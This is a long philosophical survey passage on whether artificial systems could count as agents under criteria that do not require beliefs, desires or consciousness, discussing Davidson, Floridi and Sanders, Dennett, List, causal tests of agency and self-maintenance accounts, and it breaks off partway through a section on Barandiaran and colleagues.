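# Whether artificial systems could become agents if agency does not require inner mental states

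## What agency is and what makes a criterion for it internal

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has that capacity. Philosophers have studied agency mostly in adult human beings, where nobody doubts that it exists but it is hard to say what it consists in. It is unclear whether machines that drive cars, write software and hold conversations act at all. If an agent must have beliefs, intentions or consciousness, then whether a machine can be an agent depends on whether it can have a mind. Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests for agency that require none of these, which raises the question whether an artificial system could become an agent without any inner mental life.

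### Doing something and having something happen

If a woman tips her cup on purpose and spills her coffee, the spill is something she does. If someone jogs her elbow, the spill is something that happens to her, though people may still say that she spilled it. The philosopher Donald Davidson built much of the modern theory of action on cases like these. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, adds a variant in which the person empties the cup deliberately, believing that it holds tea. Spilling the coffee is still her action, even though she didn't mean to spill coffee. The grammar of "he coughed" or "he rolled out of bed" doesn't show whether the man did it or it happened to him.

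Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates two problems that the contrast raises. The problem of action is which parts of a system's behaviour are things it does, and the problem of agenthood is whether it can act at all. Philosophers have worked almost entirely on the problem of action because their examples were healthy adults, whom they could assume to be agents. We cannot assume this of infants, insects or software. Wong grants that one could draw the contrast inside a machine, between an output that results from learning and one that results from a circuit glitch. But this would not yet show that the machine is active, in any substantial sense, when the output comes from learning.

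### The standard account of action

Most philosophers start from an account that combines a claim about descriptions with a claim about causes. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson holds that these are four descriptions of one action. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the prowler". An event is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description. So a woman who pours out coffee, thinking it is tea, is the agent of the spill. If the coffee spills because someone jogs her elbow, she is not the agent, because the spill is not intentional on her part under any description.

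An event's causal history makes it intentional. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls such a pair of attitudes the primary reason for an action. It consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The pair must also cause the action, since people sometimes have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Davidson argues that the word "because" in "she did it because she wanted to" marks a causal link, and that without this link nothing separates the reason a person acted on from a reason she merely had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reserves the name "standard theory" for this causal claim. Its "standard conception" is the weaker view that intentional action is the basic notion, from which action in general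 derives, so a philosopher can hold the conception and reject the causal theory.

Davidson saw that a belief and a desire can cause the movement they would justify without that movement being an action. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not act. They must cause it in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is. In the introduction to his essays, he concedes that his request for an analysis of agency went unanswered. Later philosophers have proposed repairs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still ranks these "deviant causal chains" as the most serious problem for the theory. The standard account is therefore incomplete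 as a test of agency, and its defenders are poorly placed to fault a rival merely for leaving some hard cases open.

On this account, whether a machine is an agent depends on whether it has beliefs and desires and whether these cause its behaviour in the right way. Davidson himself argued in 1982 that such attitudes require competence in a language, a requirement that excluded every non-human animal.

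### The textbook definition of an agent

Computer scientists use the word "agent" much more broadly. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything that one can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators. A person has eyes and hands for this, and a robot has cameras and motors. For a program, keystrokes and network packets can be percepts, and writing a file can be an action. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes an agent's behaviour by an "agent function", f: P* → A, which assigns an available action in A to every possible percept sequence in P*.

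*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrates its definition of an agent with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the current square is dirty, the cleaner sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. One could write out its behavior as a table by trying every sequence of percepts and recording the response. The table is a purely external description, since two programs that work quite differently inside can have the same table. The definition doesn't mention belief or desire.

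Other textbooks define agents just as broadly. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, list worms, thermostats, companies and countries among agents, and judge an agent by what it does. Wong objects that Russell and Norvig assume without argument that artificial systems are agents. The objection is fair to the way many people have used their textbook, but a caveat in the chapter weakens it. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" of what is and is not an agent. They add that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the input "2 + 2 =", but would learn nothing about calculators by doing so. Read with that caveat, their definition doesn't settle what makes something an agent.

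Philosophy and computer science therefore use the word in a very narrow sense and a very wide one. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that neither helps much with machines, because accounts based on mental states exclude every artificial system, while the broad accounts common in cognitive and computational science admit all of them. Both kinds of account classify a robot vacuum and a humanoid robot the same way. Longin proposes a graded account, on which agency comes in degrees or kinds, instead of a threshold account, on which every system either is an agent or is not.

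### Three meanings of "internal"

Many disputes about machine agency concern what must be going on inside the system, and "inside" can mean at least three things.

An internal criterion for agency can require conscious experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports on a panel that debated whether agency needs experience, at a symposium organised by the Canadian research consortium IVADO in May 2026. Patricia Gautrin, an AI ethicist, used the example of the philosopher's "zombie", a being that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. If agency requires experience, the zombie is not an agent, and a highly sophisticated AI system may not be one either, for the same reason.

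It can also mean mental states that represent the world and motivate behaviour, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes an intentional agent as one with states that represent what is, what ought to be and what to do, and that work together to turn perception into behaviour. Davidson's requirement is of this kind. It differs from a requirement of consciousness, because an account can require beliefs and desires while leaving open whether their owner has conscious experiences. In one of his examples, a cook adds spice to a stew to improve the taste without attending to that aim. Her act is intentional if she would have reasoned from the aim to the act had she been aware of the aim.

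Finally, "internal" can refer to the physical or functional make-up of a system: how its parts work together, whatever one says about its mind. Wong compares researchers who study agency through such structure to physiologists, and those who go by behaviour to field biologists meeting an unknown species. A physiologist might locate the difference between an action and a reflex in the central control of the whole animal's movement, for instance. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise treat an agent as a system with a suitable internal architecture, and name seven capacities that such an architecture can supply in varying degrees:

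- representing the environment, the system's own state and its options;
- having goals and directing resources at them;
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours;
- selecting a behaviour and starting it;
- planning over time and monitoring the plan;
- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome;
- doing all this more or less without outside control.

Here, an internal criterion for agency is one that requires mental states or consciousness. A non-internalist criterion requires neither, even if it depends on the details of how a system works. Some writers would also count a system's make-up as internal. Wong groups Davidson with the physiologists, in contrast to those who judge agency by behaviour, and one question at the IVADO symposium contrasted "internal states and constitutive mechanisms" with outward performance. The narrower usage suits this report's question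 better, because a bacterium's metabolism is inside it but is not a mental state.

A test of a system's functional make-up can also be a test for mental states, depending on the theory of mind. Chai and Railton's capacities include representation and goals, and on some theories a state that functions as a belief is a belief. Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system with representational states, motivational states and the capacity to intervene in its environment, and their example is a simple robot. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies this definition to a robot arm that an AI model controls. The model's weights, activations and camera input would be the representations, and an instruction to move a bowl to the sink would be the motivation. On this reading, many AI systems already qualify as agents.

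A realist about mental states will object that the arm needs the right internal states with the right contents, and that labelling its parts does not provide them. Instrumentalists hold instead that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs to a system whenever doing so yields successful predictions. An instrumentalist test uses the terms "belief" and "desire" but sets no condition on what produces the behaviour, so it counts as non-internalist here.

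In epistemology, "internalism" is the view that whatever justifies a person's belief must be in her mind or open to her own reflection. Someone can accept or reject this view without taking a position on what makes a thing an agent.

### Reasons for avoiding internal criteria

A criterion for agency that does not require mental states can be applied while people still disagree about whether machines have them. That is hard to establish, because people ordinarily judge one another's beliefs by speech and conduct, against a background of shared biology that a machine does not have. Given this uncertainty, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls AI systems agents to the extent that they adapt their behaviour as if they had beliefs and goals, and leaves aside whether they really have them. Evidence may reduce the uncertainty. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats whether a system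 has states that function as beliefs as largely an empirical question, and points out that training it merely to reduce its errors could produce such states as a by-product. Some philosophers think the answer is already clear. At the IVADO symposium, Anandi Hattiangadi denied that current language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, and described them as statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data.

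A different reason to doubt that agency requires beliefs and desires is that bacteria, animals and companies may all act without them. Bacteria swim towards food, and some philosophers regard them as minimal agents although they represent no goals. In larger animals, it is often hard to tell whether the best explanation of behaviour needs a desire, which has a content, or only a drive, which a simpler mechanism can supply. Companies sign contracts and pursue strategies, but philosophers disagree about whether a company believes anything beyond what its members believe.

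Defenders of the standard theory can present it as a theory of intentional agency, one central kind among several, so that the bacterium is no counterexample. But then a machine without beliefs might still be an agent of some simpler kind.

Appeals to non-human cases are weaker when the cases are machines. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) criticizes the standard theory for requiring mental states when non-human entities such as AI systems visibly behave like agents. But whether agent-like behaviour in an AI system amounts to agency is the point in dispute, so that behaviour cannot be evidence against the theory. Animals are better evidence because many people were confident that animals act before anyone built a machine that raised the question.

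The dispute over machine consciousness is another reason to seek a criterion for agency that does not require inner mental states. Tegan Maharaj, a machine-learning researcher, said at the symposium that agency has observable signs, such as long-term planning and direct effects on the world, whereas consciousness has no widely accepted computational equivalent. She held that the forms of agency that matter for safety and governance do not require consciousness. If agency did require it, judging whether any machine is an agent would require a theory of consciousness that nobody has.

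One risk of dropping the mental requirement is that a good mimic could count as an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that this happens if outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, because behaviour then becomes the criterion by default. Some non-internalists accept behaviour as the criterion, or ask whether treating the system as an agent best explains its behaviour. Others look for a system that maintains itself or is accountable to others.

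### Language models and AI agents

Most of the present argument concerns systems built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, trained to predict text. Given an input, it produces a likely continuation piece by piece. It picks up grammar and facts through a generic learning procedure that extracts patterns from large amounts of text, rather than from rules and facts written by programmers. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, a language model responds to an input and stops.

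"AI agent" is the engineers' term for a language model that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and a task. The surrounding program passes the task to the model, carries out whatever step the model's output specifies, such as a web search or a piece of code, and feeds the result back as new input until the task is finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arrange such systems on a scale of five levels, according to how much the model controls:

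| What the model's output controls | Their term |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the flow of the program | Simple processor |
| Which of several branches the program takes | Router |
| Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Tool call |
| Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Multi-step agent |
| New code, which the system writes and runs | Fully autonomous agent |

Engineers call such a system an agent, but that does not settle whether it is one in the sense of something that acts. Mitchell and colleagues say that artificial agents are not known to have the kind of mental states philosophers have traditionally required, so they grade the systems by autonomy rather than "agency". In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton describe AI agents that form their own plans and sub-goals while humans still set most of the final goals, as when a passenger names the destination or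 an engineer assigns the coding task. They see nothing in the general idea of agency that requires goals to come from outside the agent.

### An objection and a reply

The objection from future systems holds that artificial systems might later become agents under non-internalist criteria. These criteria don't require mental states or consciousness, so a machine that fails one today might meet it after further engineering. Someone who relies on such a criterion can therefore deny agency only to existing machines.

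According to the reply from present systems, a criterion must first correctly classify the systems that exist now without distorting the concept of agency. A criterion distorts the concept, or "denaturalises" it, as some texts put it, if it changes what "agent" covers so much that the word no longer serves the purposes people need it for. If a criterion fails with today's systems, then on this view the fact that it allows future systems to qualify shows nothing about whether machines could become agents.

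## Criteria based on behaviour and on how a system is best explained

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed one of the most influential criteria for agency in machines. They thought people could determine whether software can do good or evil without first deciding whether it has thoughts or feelings, so they based their criterion entirely on what an observer can record.

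### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

They begin with a loose idea: an agent starts a change in its environment, and a "patient" undergoes one. A man called Jan is an agent in this sense, but so is an earthquake. To keep Jan and exclude the earthquake, they add three conditions:

- interactivity, which means that the system and its environment can act on each other;
- autonomy, which means that the system can change its state without an immediate stimulus from outside;
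- adaptability, which means that its interactions can change the rules by which it passes from one state to another.

A system's state is the set of values that describe it at a given moment. A light switch is interactive, but its state changes only when someone presses it. A wall clock is autonomous because it changes state without a stimulus, but it always follows the same rule. "Autonomy" therefore means much less here than it does in ethics or politics. An email filter that revises its own sorting after the user corrects it can meet all three conditions. Floridi and Sanders also considered requiring goals, but left them out partly because machines could meet that condition too.

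Floridi and Sanders give the example of two hospital carers whom an observer watches through a camera. Both respond to the patient's condition, make decisions without waiting for a stimulus, and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. One kills the patient and the other cures her. One of the carers is a human being and the other is a machine, but the recording doesn't show which. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who can't tell them apart should accept that both are agents, and also moral agents, because their actions do good or harm. This argument depends on whether the recording includes everything relevant to agency, since an observer couldn't tell a person from a puppet either if the recording were poor enough.

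### The level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders call the choice of what to record a "level of abstraction". It is a finite, non-empty set of observables, each of which is a variable that stands for some feature of the system and has a fixed range of values. For example, an owner might discuss where a car is kept, a mechanic its engine and an insurer its running costs, so each discusses the same car at a different level. On this account, a system is or is not an agent only at a given level.

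They apply this to a hospital thermostat that reads the room temperature and data on the patients' condition and controls a heater. If an observer records the readings, the state of the device and the signal to the heater, the thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive, because it changes only in response to readings and its rule stays the same. If the observer instead records only the colour of the casing, which changes with something outside the record, such as humidity, the thermostat appears autonomous and no longer interactive. Once the observer adds humidity to the record, the thermostat no longer appears autonomous, although the device has not changed. A future thermostat that revised its own criteria for heating would count as an agent.

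A learning program shows the same dependence more clearly. In 1961 Donald Michie described Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses made of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it could face. Each box held coloured beads for the possible moves, and a bead drawn at random from the box for the current position decided the next move. If Menace lost, the operator removed a bead for each move it had played. If the game was tied he doubled those beads, and if Menace won he quadrupled them. Over time the losing moves disappeared from the boxes.

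| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moves of a single game | Yes | Yes | No |
| A long series of games and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the contents of the boxes and the operator's rules | Yes | Yes | No |

An observer who watches Menace play a single game sees no sign of learning. Over a long series of games its results improve, so the observer concludes that its way of choosing moves has changed. If the observer opens the boxes, they can see that the procedure for drawing, adding and removing beads has stayed the same and that only Menace's state, the beads in each box, has changed.

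A program can therefore be an agent for a user who cannot read its code but not for a programmer who can. Floridi and Sanders accept this, noting that most users of commercial software never see the code. But access to the code is a poor reason for denying agency. If a neuroscientist could record every state of a human brain, human learning would also look like a change of state under fixed physical laws, and Jan would fail the test along with Menace. The criterion doesn't separate people from machines at the finest level, so anyone who uses it to separate them needs a good reason to choose a coarser level.

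They deny that all levels are equally good. Observers can rank levels by how informative and coherent the resulting models are and how well they explain the data. Observers may still disagree about what the model is for. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents differ from computers, and raises the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could free its designer from responsibility. A designer can read the code, so a level that suits her customers may be wrong for her.

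### Agency without intelligence

In a 2023 article on ChatGPT, Floridi argued that language models had separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand. He called them agents without intelligence. A model can, for example, write a usable letter without understanding what the letter is about.

The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text by itself, because a user has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it. She borrows Sven Nyholm's idea of a collaborative agent, in which a human supervises a machine, and argues that this larger agent has some intelligence because its human part is intelligent.

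Her argument shows that good results depended on intelligence somewhere in the arrangement, but not that the model needed intelligence to do its part, and van Lier grants that a model can generate text without understanding. The argument also reflects how people used chatbots in 2023. An AI agent that runs its own searches and tests its own code after a single instruction leaves the user much less to supervise.

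Striano observes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether such a system lacks intelligence probably depends on whether "intelligence" means solving problems or also requires understanding and reasoning. Someone could agree with Floridi that language models act but disagree that they do so without intelligence.

Van Lier also objects that Floridi's concept of an agent is too broad to explain anything. If both Jan and the earthquake are agents, "agent" means little more than "cause", and all the useful distinctions depend on adjectives such as "moral" or "intelligence-free". This is unfair to the 2004 criterion, because Floridi and Sanders used the earthquake to show that their starting idea was too loose. But their finished criterion is still very broad. One of their examples is a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. Under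 their criterion, the paint is an agent if an observer records the vibrations and the electrical properties but not the mechanism that connects them.

Van Lier prefers a narrower idea from the philosopher Helen Steward, that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but within limits it settles when to eat and which way to go for food. What an agent can settle depends on what kind of thing it is, its history and its surroundings. Its behaviour follows stable patterns, but it can always depart from them. Van Lier calls this "indeterminate determinability", a phrase from Edmund Husserl. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) develops the same account and describes an agent's autonomy in terms of what restricts it. Philosophers who write about free will usually look instead for the inner process that makes an agent free, and that process may differ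 between kinds of agent.

Van Lier leaves open whether language models meet her condition. They choose words partly at random within a range set by their training, which resembles a stable pattern with room for departures. But it is unclear whether a model can decline to respond. She finds the same uncertainty in "self-driving laboratories", where an AI system forms hypotheses and runs experiments on a robotic platform. One could call such a laboratory autonomous, or say that it automates a whole research routine.

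Randomness within limits can't be enough for agency, because a die has it. The outcome must also be the system's own doing. On this point, van Lier claims only that it makes sense to call a system an agent if things appear to be up to it. Her narrower account therefore still relies on how a system is best described.

### The octopus's arm

Another worry about the three conditions is that a part of an agent might meet them. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's arm does. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. Information about an arm's position apparently doesn't reach the central brain. When an octopus brings an object to its mouth, the nerves in the arm determine where the arm bends. A severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours.

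An octopus's arm is interactive because it responds to what it touches and can move those objects. It is autonomous in the required sense because it works out the details of a movement without the brain. It also seems adaptable, since it stores patterns of movement that the octopus probably acquires through repeated contact with its surroundings. Yet Figà-Talamanca denies that the arm is an agent, because its behaviour makes sense only by reference to the whole octopus. If he is right, a system can meet all three conditions without being an agent.

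The case for the arm's adaptability is the weakest part of this argument, since the central brain stores what the animal learns about the objects it handles. Some researchers regard the arm as a separate cognitive system rather than only a part of the animal, perhaps even with its own consciousness, though others dispute this. A defender of Floridi and Sanders could reply that the arm is an agent at one level of abstraction and part of an agent at another. This is consistent, but it may commit the defender to saying that a severed arm remains an agent until its reflexes fail.

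Figà-Talamanca holds that, as with the arm, one can meaningfully ascribe agency to AI systems only by relating their behaviour to the person who uses them or to the wider social and technical system they belong to. He calls them "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is a part of the environment that an agent uses for some purpose. AI systems are responsive because they adjust their behaviour to some extent independently of the user, and contested because it can be hard to say whose action the result was.

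Even if the arm shows that the three conditions are too weak, showing that AI systems are not agents takes a separate argument. The comparison is persuasive for a car's route planner, since a change of route makes sense only because someone wants to arrive. But a system isn't disqualified just because its behaviour makes sense only as part of a larger whole. A worker bee's foraging makes sense only as part of the colony's activity, and a clerk's filing only as part of the office's, yet many people would say that the bee acts, and nobody doubts that the clerk does.

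A language model also does not obviously belong to a larger whole as the arm belongs to the octopus. The octopus keeps its arm alive and the arm serves that one animal, whereas a language model serves many people at once, some of whom want opposite things. When an AI agent spends hours on a programming task, the user's wishes explain why it has the task, but the task and the test results may explain why it abandoned one approach for another. The arm's local movements also have local explanations, so this is a difference of degree. Figà-Talamanca's argument applies well to a system that performs one step in a person's activity, but less well to one that plans and corrects a long series of steps. He could still insist that the system's goals come from its makers and users and do nothing to keep the system in existence, but he would then be appealing to self-maintenance.

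### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account of agency starts from how we make sense of behaviour. Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move could calculate the currents in its chips, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or study how its program works, which he calls the design stance. It is usually much easier to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then working out what it would be rational for it to do. In 2009, Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

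This definition is instrumentalist, so it doesn't require a hidden inner fact that makes it true that a system has a belief or desire. If assuming that the computer believes its queen is in danger keeps producing good predictions, that is enough, under this definition, for the computer to really believe it. Two computers with quite different programs can have the same belief, because ascribing a belief to a computer summarises a pattern in what it does and would do in other circumstances.

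To see what the stance adds, suppose an engineer tests a cleaning robot in 20 rooms, each with a new arrangement of furniture, and it reaches its charging dock by the shortest free route in 19 of them. If each run takes 30 moves and each move is in one of four directions, a table of the movements needs 2 bits per move, or 60 per run and 1,200 for all 20 runs. The hypothesis "it seeks the dock by the shortest route" might take 200 bits to state. Given the floor plans, the engineer can derive the 19 successful runs from it, and needs about 65 more bits to record which run failed and what the robot did there, for a total of about 265. The engineer can also use the hypothesis, but not the table, to predict what the robot will do in a twenty-first room.

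However, it is easy to find a better explanation than a table. Suppose the dock gives off a hum that spreads around the furniture, and the robot simply turns towards the louder side. That rule may be as short as "it seeks the dock", and it could also explain the failure, if an echo from a bare wall misled the robot. An engineer who didn't know about the hum could still use "it seeks the dock" to predict what the robot would do, but she couldn't explain why her predictions succeeded, so she would have no good idea of when they would fail. For example, if someone switched off the hum, a robot that followed sound would get lost, but one that had stored a map would not.

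### Good explanatory reasons

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List adopts much of Dennett's method and proposes to ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. For Dennett, a system that can be explained well in this way is an agent by definition. List suspects that many people will find this too dependent on the interpreter, so he treats the explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't constitute the ability. Similarly, physicists take gravity to be real because it explains how bodies move. The evidence for agency is strongest when an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is necessary and not merely convenient.

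List requires an intentional agent to have real representations of facts and goals, so he has to answer an objection that a strict follower of Dennett could ignore. A chatbot may contradict itself when a question is rephrased, which suggests that no stable state lies behind its answers. List replies partly by citing research on the internal workings of language models. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that these models had representations of space and time that stayed stable across different prompts, and that individual artificial neurons encoded coordinates. Such states could function as beliefs about where and when things are.

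List also describes a test for whether such states control what a system does, which he requires for free will but not for agency alone. The system would not perform the action without the state, and with the state it would perform the same action in other similar circumstances. In the invented example, the engineer might find a stored value for the dock's location. If she changes the value, the robot drives to the new location. If she rearranges the furniture instead, the robot still finds the original location. A robot that only followed the hum would have no such value.

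Dennett's test is instrumentalist, so it doesn't require a system to have particular internal states. List's criterion does, but it is undemanding, because the system needs only states that function as beliefs and goals, not consciousness, and outsiders can gather the evidence. Someone who wants to define agency without mental states can therefore adopt List's method of investigation but can't rely on his account of what investigators find with it.

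### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases an experiment on Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

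An earlier definition, by Orseau and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described briefly in terms of some objective. The comparison of 265 bits with 1,200 was a test of this kind. Kenton and colleagues find two faults in this definition. First, the behaviour of a system with a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress. Second, a test that looks only at what a system actually does may count the rock as an agent, because the rock perfectly serves the objective of blocking the pipe. Testing the robot in many rooms gives some protection against such accidental matches, and changing what its actions do gives more.

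Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. Ice makes it slip in the opposite direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap. After learning this over repeated trials, a mouse that is after the cheese would start going left, while a clockwork mouse would keep going right. The same would happen if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice made the mouse slip three-quarters of the time.

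To formalise this, they draw a causal graph with two layers. One layer contains the mouse's move, its position and its reward. The other contains a "mechanism" for each of these, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the move is the mouse's decision rule, for the position it is the slipperiness of the ice, and for the reward it is the placement of the cheese. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and notes which others change in response. The decision rule changes in response to the other two, which marks the move as a decision.

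To find the goal, she cuts each variable off from its effects. Once position no longer affects the reward, the decision rule stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. The reward has no effects in the model, and the rule still responds to how the cheese is placed, so the reward is the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the goals.

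The thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, so it can't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Retraining under the new conditions would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy generally does not.

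This supports Figà-Talamanca's suspicion that the agent is often larger than the machine. But the boundary between a frozen policy and an adaptive one is less clear than the thermostat example suggests. Kenton and colleagues count human beings as agents because people usually change what they do when told that their actions now have different consequences. A language model with frozen weights may also change its actions when its input contains this information. One can describe this as adaptation or as a fixed rule receiving a new input, as was also true of Menace's open boxes.

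What the definition counts as an agent also depends on which variables the investigator includes. One kind of learning program consists of an "actor", which selects actions, and a "critic", which estimates the reward that each action will bring. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, since the actor's goal is to choose actions that the critic rates highly and the critic's goal is to make its estimates accurate. A coarser model contains a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. In another example, where a human and a robot share a goal, their procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent.

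*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the procedure's result can depend on notation, which is more troubling than depending on a decision about which features of the world matter. An investigator can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper avoids this problem by defining goal-directedness in ordinary causal models, without mechanism variables. It adds that the earlier procedure is theoretical and that researchers could not apply it in practice.

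### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every attribution of agency depends on choices of this kind. Under their definition, which draws largely on work by Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these conditions requires an observer to make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

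The boundary between a system and its surroundings depends on what one wants to explain. The stick a person uses to feel her way may or may not count as part of her, and the first layers of a learning program's neural network may or may not count as part of the program. What counts as the source of an action depends on which causal variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged. Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

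Goals are the hardest case because one could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A mathematical version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer the reward a system pursues from its behaviour. A reward function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes no action worse than another. To rule out such empty goals, researchers need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's principle of usefulness as one candidate, but say it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible.

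They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Most of its steps show that many systems, or nearly all, meet a condition in one frame and fail it in another, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that every verdict on agency varies with the frame. A rock might fail at least one condition in every frame that anyone has a reason to use, and a healthy adult might meet all of them in every such frame. Similarly, in physics, an observer needs a frame of reference to measure any speed, yet the speed of light in a vacuum is the same in every inertial frame.

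### Whether observer-relative agency is genuine

Critics can object that agency isn't genuine if it depends on a level, a stance or a frame. On their view, the observer finds it useful to speak as if the machine had aims, but the machine only carries out its program. If they are right, these criteria reflect how we describe systems and leave open whether anything acts.

The best answer is that a result can depend on a description without being up to the person who gives it. Once Floridi and Sanders have fixed what to record, it is a matter of fact whether Menace's play changes over the series of games. The same is true of whether the mouse changes direction, once Kenton and colleagues have fixed the variables. In the invented example, the engineer may refuse to say that the robot seeks its dock, but that won't make a table of past movements any better at predicting the next room.

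List adds that a human being is also a physical system whose neurons fire according to physical laws, yet nobody concludes that people only seem to vote or keep promises. A description in terms of choices and goals captures patterns that a description of neurons misses, and both can be true. If having a lower-level description ruled out agency, humans would not be agents either. A critic who wants to exclude machines must therefore find another difference between them and people, such as consciousness or a living body.

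This refutes the argument that a machine can't act because it is only running a program. It helps less when two useful descriptions disagree, as they do over the thermostat and its designers, or over Menace with its boxes open and shut. Dennett can accept that in such cases there is no further fact about who or what is acting. List's realism lets him investigate further by looking for the states that control the behaviour, but it also requires those states to exist. A court or regulator deciding whether a machine had acted would need a reason to choose one description over the other, and usefulness for prediction might not be the right reason.

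## Criteria based on self-maintenance

Some biologists and philosophers think that agency begins with self-maintenance. A bacterium, for example, constantly builds and repairs itself, which keeps it distinct from the water around it. Its boundary therefore doesn't depend on an observer, whereas an observer may be able to choose whether to treat a thermostat alone or the thermostat together with its designers as the agent.

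The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the way living things are organised. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components that regenerate the network and form its boundary. In a cell, chemical reactions make the enzymes and the membrane, and without these the reactions would stop. Varela later used "autonomy" for a more general kind of organisation that need not be biological, as Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* This work gave rise to enactivism, whose notion of autonomy is far more demanding than the one Floridi and Sanders used, which a wall clock could satisfy.

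### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned this idea into a test with three conditions. They drew the conditions from what earlier definitions had in common: an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. Their main example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar.

The first condition is individuality, which means that the system produces and maintains its own boundary. The bacterium's metabolism makes its membrane and its other parts, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore propose a test for what belongs to the system. Each process in the network must depend on at least one other, support at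 least one other, and run down if cut off from the rest.

This partly answers Abel and colleagues, who argued that the boundary of an agent depends on a frame of reference. Whether one chemical reaction depends on another is a matter of fact. But an investigator still has to decide which processes to examine and how much dependence is enough.

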